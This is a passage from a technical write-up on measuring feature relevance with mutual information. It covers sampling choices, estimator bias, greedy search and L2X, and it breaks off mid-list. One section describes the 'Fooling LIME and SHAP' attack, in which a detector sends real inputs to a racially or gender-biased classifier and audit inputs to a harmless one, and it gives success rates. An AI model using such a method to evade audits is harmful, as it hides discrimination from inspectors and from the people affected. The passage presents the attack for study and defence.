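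Whether the ship's high score is an error depends on why ships and water appear together. If the classifier will only ever receive pictures of ships on water, the score is correct, because someone who sees the ship can predict the output, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses the ship. If the link is an accident of the training photographs, the score is wrong for pictures from elsewhere. Training the generator on more varied data would correct the score in the second case but would not change it in the first. Matching real records and training a predictor on masked inputs have the same weakness when they use the same photographs.

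### A feature that copies another

In the smallest example of the conflict, x1 is a fair bit, x3 always equals x1, and the classifier returns f = x1. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this example, with different numbering, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.

Under the true distribution, x3 determines x1 and therefore the output, so {3} carries the full 1 bit, the same as {1}. If the hidden features are instead drawn independently, x1 is a new coin toss unrelated to the visible x3. The output then equals 1 with probability 1/2 whatever x3 is, so {3} carries 0 bits.

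A second classifier, g = x3, returns the same output as f for every real input. The table shows how much information each feature carries about each classifier's output.

| Classifier | Feature shown | True distribution | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | {1} | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| f = x1 | {3} | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| g = x3 | {1} | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| g = x3 | {3} | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Drawing the hidden features from the true distribution gives both classifiers the same explanation. Drawing them independently gives the classifiers different explanations, but only because it produces inputs in which x1 and x3 differ, which never occur under the true distribution.

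Mixing real and artificial inputs can produce an impossible result. Suppose a bank's fraud check flags a form if x1 and x3 differ. Real forms never trigger it, so its output has an entropy of 0. If we show x1 and draw x3 independently, the check flags half of the completed forms, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Subtracting this from the first entropy gives a mutual information of −1 bit, but mutual information is never negative. This happens because the first entropy comes from real forms and the second from artificial ones. Making all features independent in both calculations gives a valid 0 bits, but it also assigns 1 bit of entropy to the output of a check that always returns the same answer on real forms.

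### Questions about the model and questions about the data

Janzing and colleagues take the copied feature as evidence that the conditional distribution is the wrong choice for explaining a model. A program's inputs cause its output, and measuring the effect of a cause requires setting it while leaving everything else unchanged. Setting x3 by hand does not change x1, whereas observing x3 reveals what x1 must be. They separate the applicant's real attributes, which may depend on one another, from the numbers that someone types into the program. Nothing prevents a person from typing an x3 that contradicts x1, so the hidden inputs should come from their usual joint distribution, regardless of the visible ones.

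They support this with experiments on linear models, defining a feature's contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. They computed Shapley values, which divide credit among features, in 1,000 runs on simulated data and 1,000 on smartphone measurements. The values came closer to these contributions with independent draws than with conditional draws. However, treating the coefficients as the correct answer already assumes that the question is about the model.

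Frye and colleagues reply that a model's formula is a poor guide to its behaviour. When features constrain one another, many different formulas give the same outputs on real data, as f = x1 and g = x3 do. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The two versions agreed on more than 98.5% of the data and were equally accurate. With independent draws, the importance of sex fell to zero in the second version, whereas conditional draws gave similar explanations for both versions.

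Their other argument is that a network's output on inputs unlike its training data can be arbitrary. They tested this on a program that detects outliers among artificial records with 20 features. In a normal record, all 20 are noisy readings of the same hidden bit, while in an outlier the first five have the opposite value. A correct explanation should give those five features the most credit. Independent draws failed to do so for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because mixing values from different records creates new outliers. Conditional draws failed far less often.

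Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is explicit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to another value from what the feature's observed value tells us about the expected prediction. In general, the two agree only if the features are independent. An engineer looking for the input that causes a fault needs to know the first, while a regulator checking whether a bank's decisions differ between men and women needs the second. Mutual information defined from the true distribution measures what the observed value tells us, which is why the copy x3 scores a full bit. Someone who computes it with independent draws is measuring something else and should say so in the explanation.

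Researchers need to state which kind of draw they used as well as name the method, because they disagree on which kind is usual. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes independent draws as dominant in recent research and in the most common software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) says they are the default in recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, while the packages shapr and xplainfi offer conditional draws. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard.

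As a compromise, Taufiq and colleagues propose drawing independently and then discarding completed inputs that lie outside the region of real data. They tested this on a model that uses only the first of two strongly correlated features. Independent draws never ranked the unused second feature higher, while the compromise did so for 4% of inputs and conditional draws for more than 30%. When they changed the model only outside a region meant to contain 99.9% of the data, independent draws ranked the second feature higher for more than half of the inputs, and the compromise did so for about 10%. When one feature is an exact copy of another, however, the compromise gives the same answer as the true distribution. If x3 is 1, it discards every completion in which x1 is 0, so {3} again carries the full bit.

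### Hiding discrimination in inputs that never occur

A company can exploit the gap between real and artificial inputs to pass an inspection. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how to do this against two popular explanation methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on slightly altered copies of an input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Both run the classifier on many unrealistic inputs.

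The attack combines two classifiers and a detector. The biased classifier uses only a sensitive feature, such as race, and the harmless one uses only features unrelated to it. The detector is trained to tell real inputs from the altered ones that LIME or SHAP would produce. Inputs it labels as real go to the biased classifier, and the rest go to the harmless one. People applying for credit or parole therefore face discrimination, while the explanation is based mostly on harmless behaviour.

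Slack and colleagues tested the attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (the COMPAS data), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The sensitive feature was race in the first two datasets and gender in the third. The harmless classifier used one or two features. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation. The last column gives the share of real cases in which the combined program still made the same decision as the biased classifier.

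| Data | LIME, one feature | SHAP, one feature | SHAP, two features | Same decisions in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The attack on LIME did not change any of the biased decisions. The attack on SHAP changed some, because its detector mistook some real inputs for artificial ones. For the communities, a quarter of the decisions changed. How well the attack worked also depended on the detector's accuracy. SHAP's explanations began to change with a fairly poor detector but changed gradually, whereas LIME's were unaffected until the detector was more accurate and then failed abruptly.

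Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the experiment on the COMPAS data and got nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, and the combination lost accuracy more slowly as the detector improved. They tested it only with detectors built against LIME or SHAP separately, not with one built against the combination.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried to remove the weakness by using generators to produce more realistic inputs. To keep the test fair, they gave the attacker the same generators. Two of the three generators made LIME much harder to deceive on the data about defendants and loan applicants, but not on the data about communities. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators miss strict relations between features, such as population shares that must add up to 100%, while the attacker's detector learns them. The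 third generator made LIME easier to deceive. IME, another method for estimating Shapley values, was fairly resistant to deception even without a generator. The researchers also recommend that the law give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) instead gives the auditor a method for detecting anomalies in the behaviour of the company's model.

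Conditional draws do not always reveal the bias either. Taufiq and colleagues repeated the attack on the data about defendants and communities, but made the supposedly harmless features correlate with race. Shapley values based on an estimated conditional distribution then ranked one of those features first more often than race. Their compromise ranked race first for most inputs and never ranked a harmless feature first.

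A feature that correlates with race carries information about decisions based on race, so an auditor should check the score of race as well as which feature ranks first. If race alone determines every real decision, its mutual information with the decision is the maximum, H(Y), under the true conditional distribution, and the classifier's behavior on unrealistic inputs cannot lower it. An estimated distribution does not guarantee this. Wäldchen and colleagues note that no existing approach can bound the error of such an estimate, which is why their method uses an adversary instead of a model of the data.

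## Estimating the information from a limited sample

Anyone explaining a real classifier has only a sample of N inputs, such as a bank's last 10,000 loan applications. Their labels are easy to get by running the classifier. It is harder to estimate how the output varies among inputs that share the visible values x_S, because few of the N inputs may share them.

### Why counting fails as k grows

The most direct way to estimate the information is to sort the inputs into cells, one for each combination of values of the features in S, and treat the share of each label in a cell as that label's probability there. One yes-or-no feature makes two cells, and 10,000 applications easily fill both. Ten such features make 1,024 cells, and 20 make 1,048,576. As Mielniczuk points out, 1,000 samples of ten evenly distributed binary features leave about one sample per cell. A cell with one input has only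 one label, so it is counted as if the features determined the output there.

The error is present even when each cell holds several inputs. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) shows that the entropy computed from sample frequencies equals the true entropy, plus a term that averages zero, minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the sample frequencies from the true probabilities. The divergence is never negative, so the computed entropy is too low on average. For a variable with r possible values and a large sample of N inputs, the average shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

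We can write the mutual information as H(X_S) + H(Y) − H(X_S, Y). With R cells and C classes, the shortfalls in the first two entropies lower the estimate and the shortfall in the third raises it. Since (RC − 1) − (R − 1) − (C − 1) = (R − 1)(C − 1), counting overestimates the information by about

(R − 1)(C − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, subtract this term to correct measurements of the information neurons convey about a stimulus. For ten binary features, two classes and 10,000 samples, the term is 0.074 bits, which is more than the 0.049 bits that savings carry about the decision of the three-bit loan classifier. Adding an eleventh binary feature that is unrelated to the output doubles the number of cells and adds another 0.074 bits, so estimates from raw counts favor larger feature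 sets even when the extra features are irrelevant.

Repeating the measurement on new samples does not reveal the error. If the features carry no information, 2N times the estimate (computed with natural logarithms) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (R − 1)(C − 1) degrees of freedom, a result that Mielniczuk reviews in a more general form. The estimate for ten useless features would therefore be about 0.074 bits on every sample, give or take 0.003. Paninski warns that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error of such estimates.

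The bias also differs between sets of the same size. The formula above assumes that every label can occur in every cell. Panzeri and Treves give a version without this assumption, which replaces (R − 1)(C − 1) with the number of cell-and-label combinations that can occur, minus R, minus C, plus 1. For the loan classifier, this expression equals 2 for {2,3}, 0 for {1,2} and −1 for all three features. Estimates from counts are therefore too high on average for {2,3}, the weaker pair, and slightly too low for the full set, which determines the decision.

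Subtracting the bias works as long as most cells hold several inputs. The general version requires knowing which combinations can occur. According to Panzeri and Treves, including every conceivable combination overcorrects, while including only those in the sample undercorrects. A popular alternative is to shuffle the labels and subtract the information that remains, but shuffling puts labels into cells where they could never occur. For the full set of loan features, this method would subtract 7/(2N ln 2) bits from an estimate that was already slightly low.

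When cells far outnumber samples, no correction helps much. Paninski calculates that the usual correction removes only half a nat (0.72 bits) of the error in an entropy estimate in this case. He also proves that if the sample size grows only as a fixed power, less than one, of the number of cells, no estimator converges to the true entropy for every distribution.

With 20 fair binary features and 10,000 samples, about 99% of the samples are alone in their cells. If the output were a coin toss unrelated to the features, the estimate from counting would still be about 0.995 bits out of a possible 1. Mölter and Goodhill (2020) prove in *Limitations to Estimating Mutual Information in Large Neural Populations* that in the limiting case, where no two samples share a cell, the estimate equals the full entropy of the label, even if label and features are independent. Little more than 20 visible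 pixels of a photograph probably match no other picture in a collection like ImageNet, so counting would give almost any set of that many pixels a perfect score.

### Distances instead of cells

Numerical features such as income cause the same trouble sooner, because almost every exact value is unique. The KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, replaces cells with distances. For each sample, it finds the distance to the m-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is the larger of the distance between their features and the distance between their outputs. It then counts the other samples whose features are closer than this (n_x) and those whose outputs are closer (n_y). The estimate, in nats, is

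I(Y; X_S) ≈ ψ(m) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If the output depends strongly on the features, the samples with similar features are mostly the ones with similar outputs. Both counts then stay small and the estimate is high.

Labels have no distances between them, so a variant for classifiers takes each sample, finds its m-th nearest neighbour with the same label, and counts how many samples of any label are at least as close. If nearly all of them share that sample's label, the features are informative.

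With many features, even the closest inputs can differ a lot, so KSG mixes inputs with different outputs and usually underestimates the information. Its estimate also depends on the units of the features, although mutual information does not. For example, recording income in dollars instead of pounds can change which applicants are nearest to each other. For strongly dependent variables, KSG needs a very large sample, because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) starts from this result, which is due to Gao and colleagues.

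### Neural networks that learn a lower bound

MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, trains a network T to tell real pairs of features and outputs from shuffled ones, in which the output comes from a different input. It relies on an inequality that holds for every bounded function T:

I(Y; X_S) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

Training raises the right-hand side, and with the best possible T the two sides are equal. The average of e^T is hard to estimate because a few shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate it. McAllester and Stratos show that an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from N samples. If the sample misses the high-scoring pairs, the second term is too small and the estimate is too large. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only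 a moderate number of samples.

*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2020) shows that under some conditions the variance of MINE can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. In the paper's experiments, existing estimators also violated basic properties of mutual information, such as additivity for independent parts. According to *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), existing sample-based estimators are brittle.

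InfoNCE is steadier. Its network sees the features of one input with B candidate outputs, one real and the rest from other inputs, and learns to pick the real one:

I(Y; X_S) ≥ average of ln [e^T(real pair) / (mean of e^T over the B candidates)].

The mean includes the real pair, so the fraction is at most B and the estimate is at most ln B, however much information there is.

McAllester and Stratos compared these methods on artificial data with 128 dimensions, using 128 samples per training step. They also tested their own estimator, which models the two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. All figures are in nats.

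| True information | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.13 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.42 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.16 |

InfoNCE's estimate cannot exceed ln 128 ≈ 4.85. These results are the best case for every method, because the researchers tuned each one towards the known answer, which nobody can do with real data.

### A predictor tested on held-out inputs

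Classifiers allow a simpler bound. Train a predictor q that gives label probabilities from the visible features alone, and measure its average log loss, also called its cross-entropy, on inputs kept out of the training. Then

I(Y; X_S) ≥ H(Y) − average of log₂ [1 / q(y | x_S)].

The inequality holds because the cross-entropy equals H(Y | X_S) plus the average divergence of the predictor's probabilities from the true ones, and this divergence cannot be negative. L2X trains a selector on a bound of the same form.

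This bound is MINE without its troublesome term, the logarithm of the average of e^T over shuffled pairs. If T is ln [q(y | x_S) / P(y)], that average is exactly 1, because the predictor's probabilities add up to 1 for every input. The logarithm is then 0, which leaves the label entropy minus the cross-entropy. When the output is one of a few labels, we can make the term zero by design, so there is little reason to estimate it by sampling.

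Testing on held-out inputs is essential. A predictor that has memorised its training inputs has almost no log loss on them, the same false certainty as in a cell with one input. Memorising does not help on new inputs, where a useless set of features tends to score at or slightly below zero. For example, when McAllester and Stratos applied their difference of entropies to randomly paired news articles, they got −2.38 bits, compared with about 120 bits for related articles.

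The bound's weakness is that it depends on the predictor as well as the features. If the output is the exclusive-or of 20 features, those features carry the full bit of information about it, but an ordinary neural network trained on 10,000 examples may learn nothing and give a bound of zero. Comparing two feature sets is fair only if their predictors are about equally good at using the information available.

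One useful check is whether the score still rises with more training data. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tests this on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a network pre-trained on far more data, the estimates soon settled near 3 and 4 bits. With networks trained from scratch, they kept rising towards those values as the sample grew. The paper concludes that the number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the compressed description that a network learns, not on the number of pixels. This is encouraging for images, but a predictor for explanations has to learn such a description from partly hidden inputs.

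### Estimators that learn from examples, and a test on fraud

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) treat estimation as a prediction problem. They generated 625,000 artificial datasets with known mutual information, each with 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions, and trained a network to predict the mutual information from the samples. They compared the network with other estimators on 2,340 test datasets, some from families of distributions not included in its training data. The table shows the mean squared error.

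| Estimator | Seen families, 10–100 samples | Seen families, 300–500 | New families, 10–100 | New families, 300–500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 30 | 27 | 37 | 43 |
| InfoNCE | 140 | 32 | 320 | 50 |
| MINE | 6,300 | 120,000 | 7,100 | 33,000 |
| MIST | 3.1 | 0.28 | 8.0 | 8.8 |

Gritsai and colleagues call KSG the next best method after MIST, but two newer estimators, FMMI and VCE, had lower errors than KSG at every sample size. VCE failed on almost half of the smallest samples, however. MIST was 4 to 80 times faster than KSG. In a feature selection test with 2 relevant features among 32, MIST found the relevant ones more reliably than KSG or MINE, especially with few samples.

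These results do not carry over directly to explanations. A squared error of 8.8 means a typical error of about 3 nats, or 4.3 bits, while a label from ten classes has at most 3.3 bits of entropy. The test datasets had up to 40 nats of mutual information, and errors are probably smaller when there is less of it. But MIST was trained on continuous data, and the MIST paper lists discrete data among the cases where it may fail. MIST can also report a range instead of a single number. The true value was above this range in 4.3% of cases for families seen in training and 27.5% for new ones.

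*MINERVA* (Muvunza, Kraev and colleagues, 2025) uses MINE to choose features. It multiplies each feature by an adjustable weight, trains the MINE network with all these weights at 1, then continues training with a penalty that pushes them towards zero. It selects the features whose weights remain above a tiny threshold.

In one test, with 30 features and 50,000 samples, the label was 1 if features 3 and 8 had equal values. Neither feature alone carries any information about the label. MINERVA selected exactly these two, as did a method called FOCI, while five other methods selected all 30. One of the five used the KSG estimator but failed because it scored each feature separately. In a harder test with 40 features, only MINERVA found the ten that mattered. A model using those ten explained 85% of the variance in new data, compared with 80% for a model using all 40.

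The advantage disappeared on real data. Muvunza and colleagues used 3 million card transactions, 0.1% of them fraudulent, with 214 features. The score below summarises precision and recall on new data.

| Features chosen by | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no selection | 214 | 0.750 |
| KSG | 197 | 0.750 |
| MINERVA, weaker penalty | 160 | 0.746 |
| MINERVA, stronger penalty | 90 | 0.736 |
| Boruta, a method based on random forests | 36 | 0.685 |

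MINERVA dropped more than half of the features with little loss, but 90 features are far too many for an explanation. Its penalty also has a theoretical flaw, because shrinking a weight only rescales the feature, which leaves its information unchanged until the weight reaches zero. The method works only to the extent that small inputs are hard for the network to use, so mutual information alone does not determine which features are kept.

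### The log N limit, and why few classes escape it

McAllester and Stratos prove that no estimator can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a limited sample. If a method computes a lower bound from N ≥ 50 samples and is correct with probability at least 0.99 for every distribution, then for any distribution, its bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96.

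The proof takes a variable with an enormous number of rare values and replaces those values with about N² others, still so rare that a sample of size N will probably contain none of them twice. The new variable has an entropy of only about 2 ln N, yet its samples show the same pattern of repeats. A method that guarantees a lower bound on the entropy of both variables therefore cannot report more than about 2 ln N for either. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so any guaranteed lower bound on the information is also one on the entropy, and the same limit applies.

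This limit hardly matters when the output is a class label. With 10,000 samples the limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits, whereas a label carries at most 1 bit with two classes and at most 10 bits with 1,000. Even with 50 samples, the limit would matter only for classifiers with more than about 370,000 classes. It matters more when the output is a numerical score, because the information can then be infinite and we can certify only a modest part of it from any sample.

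Having few classes also fixes a problem with estimating mutual information as a difference of entropies. McAllester and Stratos point out that their estimator guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound, because it models both entropies and can overestimate either. With few classes, the class frequencies in the sample give H(Y) to within about a hundredth of a bit. Only the conditional entropy then needs a model, so the estimate is again a lower bound.

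### What held-out data can certify

For a fixed set S and a predictor that has finished training, the log losses on N new inputs are independent numbers, and ordinary statistics applies to their average. If no loss can exceed F bits, the measured average is within

F √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of features in S does not appear. To keep F finite, the predictor must never give any label a probability below some floor.

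Suppose that, for the loan classifier with S = {1}, a predictor assigns a loan probability of 3/4 if the applicant has a steady income and 1% otherwise. Its largest possible loss is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. If 10,000 new applicants show exactly the expected frequencies, the lower bound on the mutual information is 0.541 bits before allowing for chance. Allowing for chance in both the losses and the label entropy, with 95% confidence overall, lowers the bound to about 0.43 bits. The true mutual information is 0.549 bits.

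Wäldchen and colleagues give a bound that needs no label probabilities. For two classes, the remaining uncertainty is at most the entropy of a yes-or-no event whose probability is the average precision. For {1}, the average precision is 0.8125, so the mutual information is at least 0.26 bits, again before any allowance for chance. The bound is loose, but it is easy to explain to someone who thinks in terms of right and wrong guesses.

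Neither bound gives an upper limit on the information. A low score may mean that the features carry little information or that the predictor is poor, and McAllester and Stratos concede that they cannot rule out future models with a far lower cross-entropy. If one set is known to carry at least 0.43 bits and another has scored only 0.2, the second may still carry more. Counting can show which carries more when there are few cells and each holds many examples, as with the three loan features. Otherwise, the only upper limit that holds for every set is H(Y). A set known to come within 0.05 bits of H(Y) is therefore within 0.05 bits of the best set, but short explanations rarely come that close.

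The number of feature sets also makes a full comparison harder. There are 142,506 ways to choose 5 features from 30, and about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 from 100. Making the interval valid for all 142,506 sets at once only doubles its width, and 17 trillion sets would only triple it, because the width depends on the logarithm of the number of sets. The comparison is hard because each set has its own conditional distribution, which a predictor must learn. A generative model of the hidden features can supply new inputs for any set, but its errors carry over into the estimate.

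### The best of many estimates is too high

A search reports the set with the highest estimate, which is often inflated by chance in the sample. Suppose the loan form has 1,000 yes-or-no entries unrelated to the decision and to one another, and the bank has 100 applications. Estimated by counting, each irrelevant entry scores about 0.007 bits on average, but the best of the 1,000 will typically score about 0.083. Savings will score about 0.056 on average, so the search will probably rank an irrelevant entry above savings. Subtracting the average bias from every score does not change the ranking.

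The same happens among useful features. Savings and a guarantor are equally informative about the loan, so the higher of their two estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. The overestimate grows with more candidate features or fewer samples.

To correct the reported value, one can train the predictors and run the search on one part of the sample, then measure the winning set on another part that has not been used. In the loan example, with 100 new applications, the estimate for the lucky entry would fall to about 0.007 bits by counting, and to zero or slightly less with a held-out predictor. Muvunza and colleagues split the card transactions this way, using one third to choose features, one third to train the fraud model and one third to test it.

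The new data loses its value if someone looks at the result, returns to the search and tests the next winner on the same inputs. It is safer to decide in advance how many finalists to test and divide δ by that number. With ten finalists and 95% confidence, this widens each interval by about 27%. The new data corrects the winner's score but cannot recover a better set that scored too low by chance during the search. Reducing that risk requires more inputs or less noisy estimates in the search itself.

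## Searching for the set, one input at a time or with a trained selector

Even with perfect estimates, finding the best set means searching among many candidates. A table with 14 features has 3,432 sets of seven. An image divided into 49 patches has 211,876 sets of four, and an image of 784 pixels has about 2 × 10²² sets of ten.

Trying every set is feasible for the table. Given a predictor that accepts any set of visible features, scoring 3,432 sets on 10,000 inputs takes 34 million runs of a small network, which a graphics processor can finish in minutes. Scoring all 211,876 sets of patches is manageable for a single image, at one run per set, but takes 2.1 billion runs for 10,000 images. A computer that scored a million sets per second would need about 700 million years to try every set of ten pixels.

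If the score is the average information, the search only needs to consider sets of exactly k features, because adding a feature never lowers the average. But adding a feature can increase the log loss on a single input, so a full search for one input must also include the smaller sets. For the patches, this adds only 19,650 sets.

### Adding one feature at a time

Greedy selection replaces the full search with a series of small choices:

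1. Start with an empty set S.
2. For every feature j outside S, estimate I(Y; X_j | X_S), the information that j adds.
3. Add the feature that adds the most.
4. Repeat until S has k features or nothing adds any information.

Choosing ten of 784 pixels this way requires computing 7,795 scores instead of 2 × 10²². On the loan classifier, f(x) = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), the search adds x1 first (a gain of 0.549 bits), then x2 or x3 (0.156 bits), then the last feature (0.250 bits). It finds the best set of every size.

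The same steps work for a single input if its log loss replaces the average. For the applicant with a steady income but no savings or guarantor, (1,0,0), the search starts with x2 or x3 and then adds the other. Together they fully explain the refusal. Choosing four of an image's 49 patches this way takes 190 runs of the predictor.

*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2005) uses the exclusive-or function to show how the greedy search can fail. The two inputs, x1 and x2, together provide 1 bit of information about the output, but neither provides any alone. Every score in the first round is therefore zero, and the search returns the empty set.

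Forcing the search to continue doesn't help if a feature the classifier ignores is weakly correlated with its output. Suppose a third such feature, x3, matches the output 60% of the time. It carries 0.029 bits, so the search takes it first. Neither x1 nor x2 alone adds any information to x3, so the search ends with a pair that carries 0.029 bits, while the best pair, x1 and x2, carries 1 bit.

Backward elimination, which starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal loses the least information, would solve this example. Removing x3 loses no information, while removing x1 or x2 loses 0.971 bits. But the first steps require estimating the information in very large sets, which is the hardest to estimate from a limited sample.

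The greedy search can find some combined effects. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) analyses features that help only by clarifying another feature. For example, a disease and a vaccination might both raise the same blood value. The vaccination alone gives no information about the disease, so it scores zero until the blood value is known. The blood value always scores above zero, so the search picks it first, and the vaccination can then score above zero too. With exclusive-or, neither feature scores above zero on its own, so the search has no such starting point.

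### When the greedy set is close to the best

Greedy selection has a guarantee if the score is submodular, meaning that features show diminishing returns. A feature never adds more to the score of a larger set than to the score of a smaller set contained in it.

Suppose the best set of k features carries B bits and the greedy search has found a set S that carries less. Adding all k features of the best set to S would close the gap. With diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap alone, and the greedy step does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of B. The greedy set carries at least 75% of the best possible information for k = 2, 65% for k = 10, and more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for any k.

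The guarantee also limits how much better any other method could do. If the scores are accurate and the greedy search reaches 0.5 bits with ten features, no set of ten features carries more than 0.77 bits.

Krause and Guestrin prove that information has diminishing returns when the features are independent of one another given the output. The information that feature j adds to S is then

I(Y; X_j | X_S) = H(X_j | X_S) − H(X_j | Y).

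The first term can't increase as S grows, because knowing more never raises the average uncertainty about X_j. The second term doesn't depend on S. The condition holds for naive Bayes models, which assume that features are independent given the class. A diagnosis fits this assumption if each symptom depends on the disease but not on the other symptoms.

Classifiers often violate this condition, because their outputs depend on combinations of features. When the features are independent without conditioning on the output, returns never diminish, because I(Y; X_j | X_S) equals I(X_j; Y, X_S), the information that the output and S together carry about feature j, which cannot shrink as S grows. In the loan example, savings add more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Real features usually lie between these two extremes, so the theorem does not guarantee a good greedy result on real data, and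 any such result is an observation about that particular data.

### Shortcuts that look only at pairs

The greedy search uses I(Y; X_j | X_S), which takes more data to estimate reliably as S grows. Researchers therefore devised scores that use at most two features at a time, including the popular mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance) and JMI (joint mutual information).

Brown and colleagues compare such scores with the exact quantity by splitting it into three parts:

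I(Y; X_j | X_S) = I(X_j; Y) − I(X_j; X_S) + I(X_j; X_S | Y).

The three parts are the feature's own information about the output, its overlap with S, and its overlap with S among inputs with the same output. The last part has a plus sign, so a feature that correlates with S can still be worth adding if the correlation is stronger within classes than overall.

The mRMR score replaces the overlap with an average over pairs and drops the last part:

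mRMR(j) = I(X_j; Y) − average over i in S of I(X_j; X_i).

JMI keeps all three parts, in pairwise form:

JMI(j) = I(X_j; Y) − average over i in S of [I(X_j; X_i) − I(X_j; X_i | Y)].

It gives the same ranking as adding up I(Y; X_i, X_j), the information in the pair, over all i in S.

Both scores assume that the features in S are independent given the candidate feature, and also given both the candidate and the output. Because mRMR drops the last part, it also assumes that any two features are independent given the output. Both scores take an average where the derivation calls for a sum, so each overlap gets less weight as S grows. Brown and colleagues interpret this as a growing belief that the features are independent, and for JMI also that they are independent given the output. They also show that mRMR is not equivalent to the exact score, contrary to its inventors' claim.

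Dropping this part makes mRMR fail on the exclusive-or of x1 and x2. Once S contains x1, mRMR gives x2 a score of 0, the same as an irrelevant feature, while JMI gives it 1 bit. JMI still can't identify x1 as the first feature to choose, and it fails completely on the exclusive-or of three bits, where every pair of inputs provides 0 bits of information about the output.

In Brown and colleagues' experiments, JMI had the best balance of accuracy, stability and performance on small samples. Researchers still use these scores on small tables. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) compares its own method with JMI and CMIM, each of which selects three features. CMIM is a related, more conservative score that rates a candidate by the least it adds to any one feature in S.

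### L2X: training a network to choose

These searches usually produce one set for all inputs, so finding a set for each input means repeating the search. L2X, the method of Chen and colleagues, trains a selector once, then runs it once to explain each input. Training requires a set size k, a collection of unlabelled inputs, and a classifier that returns class probabilities P(y | x).

The aim is a selector whose choices maximise I(Y; X_S). L2X trains it together with a predictor, whose output q gives the same lower bound as a predictor tested on held-out inputs:

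I(Y; X_S) ≥ H(Y) + average of log₂ q(Y | X_S).

Neither network can change H(Y), so training only has to raise the last term. The two sides are equal when the predictor's probabilities are correct. The same objective can therefore improve both networks, since a better predictor brings the bound closer to the true information and a better selector raises the information itself. Like any method that trains a predictor on masked inputs, L2X needs no separate model of the hidden features. But the selector sees the whole input, so its choice of features can itself give the predictor information about the output. This is called output encoding, and the bound includes that information too.

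L2X uses one network for all sets of features. Training a separate predictor for each set would require 211,876 networks when choosing four of 49 patches. The network's input always has the full length, with zeros in place of hidden features. For text, the list of numbers that represents a hidden word becomes all zeros.

#### Making the choice trainable

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which measures how a small change in each of a network's settings would change the result. Choosing features prevents this because a small change in the selector's scores usually leaves the chosen set the same and occasionally swaps one feature for another, so there is no useful gradient.

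L2X gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax trick. The selector's scores define a probability p_i for each feature. For each feature, the program draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and computes G_i = −ln(−ln u_i). Picking the feature with the largest ln p_i + G_i is the same as drawing a feature at random with the probabilities p_i. The trick replaces this all-or-nothing pick with weights that add up to 1:

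C_i = exp[(ln p_i + G_i)/τ] / Σ exp[(ln p_j + G_j)/τ], summing over all features j.

The temperature τ controls how close the weights come to a single choice. For example, if three features have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random draws are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, the second feature gets the largest weight. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.27, 0.62 and 0.11. With τ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues use, the second feature gets 0.9997 and the others almost zero. The weights still change smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent works.

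To select k features, L2X draws k such lists of weights independently and keeps the largest weight for each feature, which gives a soft mask V. Two draws may pick the same feature, and the mask then selects fewer than k. This happens more often as the selector improves. If the selector puts equal probability on the four right patches and none on the others, four draws pick all four patches 9% of the time, and the predictor receives 2.7 patches on average.

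#### The training loop and the explanation

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Take a batch of inputs and run the classifier on them to get its class probabilities.
2. Run the selector on each whole input to get a score for every feature.
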